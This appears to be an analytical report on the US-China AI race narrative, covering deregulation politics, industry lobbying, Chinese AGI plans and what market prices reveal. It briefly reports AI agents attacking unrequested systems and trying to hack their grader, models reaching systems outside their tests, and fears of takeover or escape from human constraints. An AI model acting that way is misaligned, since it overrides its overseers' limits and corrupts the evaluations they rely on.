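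Politicians sometimes cited the race to justify decisions they had already made. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies". But the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order the previous July, so R1 can't have been the reason.

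In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* (NTD, 2025) reports that Trump said at the launch, "America is the country that started the AI race", and declared that it would win. The plan's first line describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, but its 28 pages never mention AGI. The plan includes a version of the prize belief, in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and enjoy broad economic and military benefits. This version has no threshold to cross, because the size of an ecosystem is a matter of degree.

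Several of the officials behind this policy rejected the idea that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", though he said this before the models of 2026 came out. David Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The administration that produced perhaps the most prominent race document of the decade had therefore largely dropped the idea of a single finish line.

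The change affected chip policy. Biden's officials increasingly believed that whoever reached AGI first would dominate for good, so they tried to deny China the chips needed to build it. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Both administrations said they were racing China, but they disagreed about how such a race ends and drew nearly opposite conclusions about exports.

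This comparison is better evidence about the threshold idea than any single speech, because the word "race" stayed the same while the belief about AGI changed. It suggests that the belief influences which kind of race a government runs. The comparison is rough, though, because the president, his party, his advisers and the companies with the best access to the White House also changed. Nvidia, which makes the chips, had its own reasons to want to sell them, and the Trump administration has been inconsistent about export controls.

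### What the race argument was for

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He finds this belief particularly in the United States and China, in both government speeches and company lobbying. Vice President Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. A month later, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

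That warning came in OpenAI's advice on the coming Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document and found that OpenAI invoked the country in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on AI training material. The count shows how much OpenAI relied on the argument, but not whether it persuaded the government. Companies that want something from a government naturally borrow its language, and the US government had been talking about dominance since January. Counting the same words in OpenAI's advice to governments with other priorities would be more informative.

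Opponents of regulation have had mixed results with the race argument. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Opponents warned on a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed it, but he said he objected because it regulated only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a lighter safety law.

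In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban said that America would otherwise lose the arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then pursued a similar aim without Congress. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order intended to protect American innovation from inconsistent and costly state laws.

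Decision-makers only occasionally name the race as their reason for a particular choice. On May 21, 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on advanced AI because he disliked the text. He said America was leading China and he didn't want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Less than two weeks later, he issued an order that set up a voluntary 30-day government review of new models. Some in the industry had expected a longer review. The race argument delayed the order and may have weakened it, but did not stop it. Trump was also defending a lead he believed America already had, and his argument did not depend on AI reaching a threshold such as AGI.

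The three assumptions that Abiri finds behind the Regulation Sacrifice also don't depend on AGI. They are that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation considerably, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He disputes all three. Against the idea that a lead lasts, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so it is foolish to give up safeguards permanently for a lead that lasts months. AGI comes into his argument mainly as a long-term danger that deregulation would make worse. The whole case for deregulation can be made without AGI, and Zuckerberg made most of it that way in 2018.

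Companies wanted contracts as well as lighter rules. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, and Scale AI both pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Palantir later won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022. Transformer reports the lobbying and the contracts together, but the Pentagon might have bought the same software anyway, since it also buys from firms that say nothing about China.

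### Whether companies sold the story to Washington

Transformer's central claim is that Silicon Valley persuaded Washington to see AI as a race, and it has plenty of evidence that companies tried to. In 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". People also moved between the industry and the government. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Helberg, who had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, advised the head of Palantir and later joined the State Department.

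Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer presents this as a sign of how useful the race story is to lobbyists. It also suggests that the people being lobbied were already worried about China, or the word would not have had that effect.

Other evidence suggests that many officials believed in the race without anyone selling them the idea. In January 2025 Axios journalists wrote that every background conversation they'd had with Biden's most senior officials "came back to China". Officials who speak anonymously to reporters still want to make an impression, but these officials weren't seeking a contract. Kuiken says he proposed the AGI programme himself. Altman's early attempt to sell intelligence officials on an AGI race left at least one of them unimpressed.

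Companies also drew opposite conclusions from the race. Nvidia said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic's Amodei wanted tighter export controls because China might overtake America if it built "powerful AI" first. Some companies could present whichever policy the government chose as the way to beat China, so the government's choice doesn't show how successfully companies used the argument.

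Some of the pressure for export controls came from people worried about catastrophe rather than companies seeking sales. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded research institutes that advised on AI and China, and paid for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its main funder.

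The idea of a rivalry with China and the idea of AGI most likely reached officials by different routes. Washington had long regarded China as its main competitor, and companies exploited that belief more than they created it. The idea that the rivalry was a race to AGI came from a small circle of AI researchers, company leaders and foundations, and officials such as Kuiken adopted it. This would explain why race talk survived a change of president so easily and belief in imminent AGI did not.

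Transformer also reports a possible harm from the Action Plan's wording. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said its first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a secondhand remark from one person, but it concerns the effect of the plan's language rather than its policies. If such remarks are typical, Washington's race talk could help create the Chinese competitor it describes.

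### The same threshold, used to slow down

In September 2026 several prominent people used the idea of a dangerous threshold to argue for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones, but he had since changed his mind.

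One was that, since roughly the summer, AI had begun to speed up AI development across the industry. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger.

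He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that everyone complies.

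Amodei and the Review Commission both expect AI's effects to become enormous after a certain point. The Commission concluded that America should hurry towards that point, and Amodei that companies should approach it slowly, so belief in such a threshold can't be enough to produce a race. Amodei's reasons also concern what the systems had started to do, which fits the view that people respond to AI's capabilities rather than to the words used about it. But he had not given up the race, and promised that coordination would give developers more time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead.

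Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubted that Amodei was the right person to set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. That gave it a selfish reason to favour a general slowdown, which would tend to preserve its lead. The warning may still be true, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to want someone else to write the rules.

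Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on September 23 that would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees at leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

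*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people would call that AGI, which shows how far the labels have drifted. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a much narrower group. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the broad part of the definition would seem to outlaw a system that already exists, and the new department would have to supervise its destruction.

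A vague definition of AGI causes more trouble in criminal law than in a race to build it, because a court that might send someone to prison for up to 20 years has to decide whether a particular system counts as AGI. A company can pursue AGI for years without proving that it has achieved it.

Six days later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document that used the president's new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

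- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

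Despite its name, the accord sets no threshold. It deals with dangers that models already pose, and it followed a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached systems outside their tests. It is voluntary, and Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for getting the companies to accept responsibility. The text allows for later laws, so both men could cite it in support of their views.

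### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he outlined a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how far AI may be used to improve AI, and slower frontier development. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the company had moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects.

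Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the run starts later but can presumably use better methods.

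If the estimate is roughly right, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Anthropic's own progress hardly slowed. The delay could still have been worthwhile, since Amodei's stated aim was for training to begin with better security and alignment, which a forecast of arrival dates doesn't measure.

The law Amodei proposes would slow progress more. A company that develops a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If that version applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

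This proposal uses the threshold idea more modestly. Amodei says that AI's improvement of AI is a broad spectrum, though people often treat it as either happening or not. At one end, a model helps to filter data, and at the other, models build their own successors without human involvement. He wants the law to draw a line somewhere in between. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such a line without believing that AI's effects change abruptly there, much as a speed limit doesn't imply that driving becomes dangerous at one exact speed.

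Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious about an agreement. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want America to resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

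## What Chinese documents and conduct show about a race to AGI

Advice to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China is useful only if someone knows how fast China is moving and what it is aiming for. The Review Commission's call for an American AGI programme rested on the belief that China was racing towards AGI. Chinese plans and speeches leave little doubt that the government wants to lead in AI. They are much weaker evidence that it wants to reach AGI first and gain a lasting advantage, though the evidence from 2026 is more mixed than that from 2025.

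### What the Chinese term means

The Chinese term usually translated as AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Tongyong* is an ordinary word for something that serves many purposes, and the last four characters mean "artificial intelligence". Transformer notes that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" would be a more direct translation, and that the Chinese term is less loaded than the English one.

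An official who promises to support 通用人工智能 may mean AGI, or just software that does many jobs instead of one. ChatGPT already fit the weaker meaning in 2022. A translator who picks the wrong meaning can make an industrial policy look like a bid for AGI, or hide a real bid.

ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that when Beijing used the term 通用人工智能 in 2017, it could safely be read as a model with many uses, but that it no longer can. The 2026 five-year plan lists 通用人工智能 and general-purpose large models as separate tracks, so the term presumably now means something more. State media also distinguish it from superintelligence. The *People's Daily* dialogue *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026) begins with people's enthusiasm for AGI and treats "super AI" as a different subject.

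In Chinese business, the English abbreviation "AGI" can mean almost nothing. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where people joke that the place is "all about bubbles". Qian advises anyone who wonders whether China takes AGI seriously to settle first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. This is good advice because the government, the companies and the scientists want different things.

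### What the plans ask for

China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 sets a competitive goal, but a country can lead by a little or a lot, and no single invention would decide which country leads.

The later AI+ Initiative is the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, and according to Transformer it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the country's industries, most urgently to strengthen the economy and respond to demographic problems. In the *People's Daily*, the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison alone proves little, since OpenAI's chief executive also used steam and electricity in April 2026, to suggest how much bigger AI would be.

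China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. Transformer reads this cautious wording as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any approach, and "explore" would be an odd word for a crash programme. ChinaTalk puts more weight on the plan including AGI at all, as a goal of its own. Both readings seem right to me, since a government can take a goal seriously without knowing how to reach it.

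Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state effort to build AGI at scale would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, also saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project, and pointed instead to an April 2025 law that promised private businesses stronger rights. This is fair evidence against a state-run race. But America has no such project either, and its companies are the ones racing, so Chinese companies deserve the same scrutiny.

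### What the companies want

Some Chinese executives, including the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, have said that they are pursuing AGI. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was "a certainty" and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence (quoted in Johnson 2025, for the Jamestown Foundation). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba beside Meta among the established companies that aim for superintelligence.

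By November 2026 some Chinese companies were talking about AI that improves itself, the feature that would do most to make a short lead decisive. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". It also gives the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu looks like an exception. If the impression is right, most of them don't hold the belief that would make a desperate race worthwhile.

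Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley, and with each other, about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that the top state-funded institutes are exploring this approach alongside China's heavy investment in large models. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese scientists who favour self-improvement mostly don't expect software alone to cause a rapid intelligence explosion. Robots and factories take time to build, so on this view a lead of a few months would be worth less. But an American analyst who watched only language models could miss a Chinese advance in another approach.

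Chinese investment in AI looks modest. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. That comparison makes the case against a race look stronger than it is, because Alibaba and Tencent can fund AI from their other businesses. Graham Allison gives a broader figure that also suggests modest investment, with Chinese AI companies investing about a tenth as much as the American giants. But low spending is weak evidence of low ambition when export controls limit what the money can buy.

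Zhou (2026) reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek and Zhipu followed with strong models. Zhou describes an escalating contest between models and a narrowing gap with America, so Chinese writers evidently talk about competition too.

Johnson makes the fullest case that the state is behind China's pursuit of AGI. The government builds computing centres, funds research programmes and competitions, and sets standards for testing models, while it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. Johnson concludes that the Party now sees AGI as attainable and necessary. The support is real, but a government that saw AI only as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, would also build computing centres. Wu's speech is better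 evidence of Alibaba's aims than of the Party's beliefs.

### Whether the race began as a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has worried about talk of an AI race for most of a decade. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both the talk and a real race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners. They also wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead in AI.

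His later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, is blunter. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, it concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries compete in AI and will go on competing, but they deny that China's leaders have made AGI a national target. They report that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent. They wrote that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using China as the justification.

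Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI development will at some point undergo a "phase change", after which the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. The fiction he describes therefore concerns the rival, not the reward, and he considers it dangerous for that reason. If the reward might be real, a country that hears often enough that it is in a race has a reason to start racing.

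Rendall and colleagues add that during the nuclear arms race, governments imposed far more secrecy and far tighter controls on technology than they do now. They also note that Washington has at times allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips, which is odd for a country in a race for survival. Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian firms with little or no connection to the armed forces.

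Chinese companies' practice of giving models away is harder to reconcile with a race for a decisive prize. Kimi K3 and the rival models from DeepSeek and Zhipu all came with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A company that expected to win everything by reaching AGI first would be unlikely to give its work to competitors. However, it might do so while it was behind, to reduce the leader's reward, and it might keep a better model for itself.

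That openness may not last. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of July 7, 2026, that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The government might want such limits because it has begun to see AI as a strategic prize, or because it worries about foreigners using Chinese models for hacking.

### The warnings of November 2026

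On November 3, 2026, China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such lawmaking is some evidence against the claim that China will cut every corner to win, but it does not prove restraint. Work on a general AI law dates to mid-2023, according to The Wire China, and a country can regulate chatbots strictly while it pushes ahead with stronger systems.

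Two weeks later, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

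The short passage follows more familiar complaints about faked recordings, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely to mean a burst of progress. Others may treat the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. But the journal repeated the warning on its website on November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently still stood by it.

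How Qing Yuan used the idea of an intelligence explosion matters more here than how strongly the essay was worded. An intelligence explosion is the purest form of the threshold idea, and Aschenbrenner used it to argue that America had to get there first. Qing Yuan concluded instead that the dangers cross borders and no country can manage them alone, and the essay doesn't present getting there first as a prize.

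It doesn't follow that China wants to slow down. A companion piece on the website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends keeping AI under human control while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment. Its wording on control closely follows a speech that President Xi Jinping gave in July, so at least that part has his backing.

Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

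### Whether American controls create the rival

On the day of that meeting, a new American rule took effect. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in such data centres abroad without importing any.

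The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That implies a gap of about six months now. With a year between releases, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, even if every release matched the best models on the day it came out. Moonshot would probably fall further behind than that, because a lab with less computing power also runs fewer experiments. But the estimate is for a total loss of access, and the rule allows for licences.

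Controls can slow a Chinese lab, but Triolo objects that they also give China reasons to compete that it didn't have before. He describes the arms race to AGI as an apparent "self-fulfilling prophecy", driven by fear of what happens if the other side gets there first. His evidence includes Beijing's bans on critical mineral exports and Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. He also fears that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

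Huawei's effort is good evidence that export controls provoke a response, but not that the response is a race to AGI. A government that cared only about factories and hospitals would still want chips that a foreign power can't cut off. The effort suggests that American policy may have helped create a stronger competitor in chips, but it doesn't show what that competitor wants the chips for.

The effects of talk and controls on how much computing power China buys can also cancel out. In the simple contest model, if race talk doubles the prize gap as Beijing sees it and controls double the price of computing power, China buys the same amount of computing power as before but spends twice as much on it. An American official who looked only at the budget would think the race was speeding up.

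The timing of events also complicates the charge that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. American fears of losing began as a reaction to China's 2017 plan, so Washington didn't invent the competition. Three years after the first chip controls, China's main AI strategy still left out AGI. AGI then appeared as a goal in the 2026 plan, and company leaders began to discuss self-improvement openly, which is roughly what the charge predicts. But AI became far more capable over the same period, and that alone could have changed minds in Beijing. Rendall and colleagues describe a future danger that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

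### How Chinese readers have reacted

Apart from the Shanghai conference remark about America's AI Action Plan, there is little direct evidence of Chinese reactions. Qing Yuan complains that "individual countries" treat AI as a security matter and repeatedly impose export controls. According to Qing, this makes it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. The complaint publicly describes the harm that critics predict, but a Party journal would blame America for the lack of cooperation in any case.

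American talk of an AGI race reaches Chinese readers. Yu (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column on the Sina Finance site, reports Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2030 and his description of a contest between states, but does so in a discussion of human extinction. When Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", Mei (2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, presented the change as part of an American effort to turn AI into a project of national strategic competition. China's foreign ministry responded more mildly, saying that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

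Few relevant polls exist. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whom will go on to influential jobs. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and America, and only 17% thought it could threaten the human race. 43% opposed a worldwide six-month pause, while 35% supported one. Corvino and Li did not ask whether China should reach AGI first. Respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to collect payment, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that people under an authoritarian government may give the answers they think it wants.

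Official texts share this weakness to a greater degree. A government would publish plans about factories and hospitals whether or not it had a secret AGI programme. Kuiken's advice to assume a Chinese surprise relies on that uncertainty, but the same reasoning would justify racing against any country that can keep a secret. Conduct is harder to fake. If Beijing took scarce chips from many companies and gave them to one project, or stopped its best labs from publishing their models, that would be much better evidence of a race than a speech.

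## What market prices show about labels and expectations

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so the prices they pay are harder to fake than an official's speech. Prices might show whether a word alone can make a company more valuable, and whether investors are already betting on AGI. The internet boom of the late 1990s is a fairly good test of the first question. The second is much harder to answer from today's prices, because the same price can fit many different beliefs.

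### How to measure a word's effect

Economists measure the effect of an announcement with an event study. They work out how a company's shares normally move with the rest of the market and subtract that from what the shares actually did. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market

Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market. On the day the company announces a new name, the market rises by 2% and the share by 8%. The market's rise accounts for 3 percentage points of the share's rise, so the abnormal return is 5%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives a cumulative figure, which includes the effect of trades by investors who heard the news early or reacted late.

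An event study attributes any unusual price movement in the days around an announcement to the announcement itself. Averaging over many companies removes coincidences, but not the effects of other news that tends to come with a name change, such as a new strategy.

### Adding ".com" and dropping it

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), by the finance scholars Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, is the closest test of whether a label alone affects share prices. It covers 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares earned a cumulative abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain hardly depended on how much internet business a company had. It also didn't fade afterwards, although the name changes all came before the crash of 2000.

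Investors gave some weight to what companies did beyond changing their names. In another set of ".com" name changes from the same boom, share prices rose more when a company also made strategic investments, though a purely cosmetic name change was enough to raise them.

After the dot-com crash, companies began to remove ".com" from their names. *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn* (Cooper, Khorana and colleagues, 2005) found that this raised share prices, with a cumulative abnormal return of about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement. Investors had also rewarded companies for adding ".com" during the boom, so the label's effect depended on whether the internet was in fashion. If "AGI" works in the same way, a company that gains from using the word in a boom could later gain by dropping it.

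Companies have since added other words to their names, including "crypto", according to the University of Utah's Eccles School, where Cooper teaches. In December 2017 the soft-drink company Long Island Iced Tea announced that it would become Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), by Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, found that share prices jumped when companies first announced vague plans for blockchain, then fell back over the following weeks.

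### Why today's largest investors may differ

Many of the companies in the ".com" study were small and traded outside the main exchanges. Few professional analysts follow such companies, a handful of eager buyers can move the price, and sceptics find it hard to bet against the shares. The companies also chose to change their names when investors were excited. A 74% gain adds about $15 million to a company worth $20 million but would add nearly $3 trillion to one worth $4 trillion, so investors would have far more reason to check whether anything but the larger company's name had changed.

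This makes the study a poor guide to the shares of Microsoft or Nvidia, but it may be a better guide to private AI companies. Although a large investor in a private company can inspect its accounts, sceptics have no easy way to bet against it, so the most optimistic investors can still set the price.

Words may sometimes move the share prices of large companies too. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay written as a memo from June 2028, in which companies replace office workers with AI and consumer spending collapses. Stocks fell around the time the essay spread, and some people blamed it. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist takes the episode as a sign that investors look many years ahead, though he doubts the essay's economics. Even if the essay caused the fall, it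 gave investors a detailed story about what AI would do, not just a label.

### False claims about AI

US authorities have accused companies of making false claims about their use of AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements over such claims with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which together paid $400,000. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when human contractors did most of the work.

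These cases suggest that companies expect investors to pay for AI, but the cases are weak evidence about the effect of labels. Nate's investors thought they were investing in a working technology, and the company could have deceived them just as well by calling it something else.

The cases also depended on claims that someone could check, such as how many purchases the software completed. Vague claims about AGI are harder to disprove, so a lack of fraud cases over AGI would be weak evidence of whether companies exaggerate how close they are to achieving it.

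### What a high price can mean

Suppose a company would be worth $200 billion without AGI and $10 trillion if it builds AGI. If investors think it has a 5% chance, and ignoring any allowance for delay or risk, the company is worth:

0.95 × $200 billion + 0.05 × $10 trillion = $690 billion

At a 2% chance, it is worth $396 billion. As in the contest model, the label "AGI" matters only if it changes what people believe, here about the probability or the payoff. If investors raise their estimate from 2% to 5% because of the label, the price rises by 74%, which happens to match the ".com" effect.

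An outsider sees only the price, and many beliefs lead to nearly the same one:

| Value without AGI | Value with AGI | Chance of AGI | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $10 trillion | 5% | $690 billion |
| $200 billion | $5 trillion | 10.2% | $690 billion |
| $400 billion | $10 trillion | 3% | $688 billion |
| $690 billion | Irrelevant | 0% | $690 billion |

A price of $690 billion is not by itself proof of AGI hype. For investors with the beliefs in the first row, 71% of the price comes from the chance of AGI, but those with the beliefs in the last row are betting on ordinary software sales.

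A later crash wouldn't prove that investors had overestimated the company's chance of building AGI. Even if they were right to put it at 5%, there would still be a 95% chance that the company fails to build AGI and its value drops from $690 billion to $200 billion.

If only one company can win the $10 trillion prize, investors can check for overpricing without knowing the true odds, because the competitors' chances can't add up to more than 100%. Suppose twelve such companies each sell for $1.2 trillion. Each price implies a 12% chance of winning, for a total of 144%, so investors must be overpaying for at least some of the companies. If several companies could each earn $10 trillion, the same prices could be reasonable. An investor who believes in a winner-take-all race therefore has less reason to pay high prices for every competitor.

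### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Unlike shares, government bonds pay the same whichever company builds AGI. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a blog post, and then in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that investors who expected AI to transform the economy soon would push up long-term real interest rates (the returns on loans after inflation).

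People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have even less. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. A textbook formula for the real interest rate *r* puts this together:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, no risk of extinction, growth at 2% and *γ* equal to 1, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30%, roughly Halperin's benchmark for transformative AI, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the yearly extinction risk is 5%, the rate rises to 8%.

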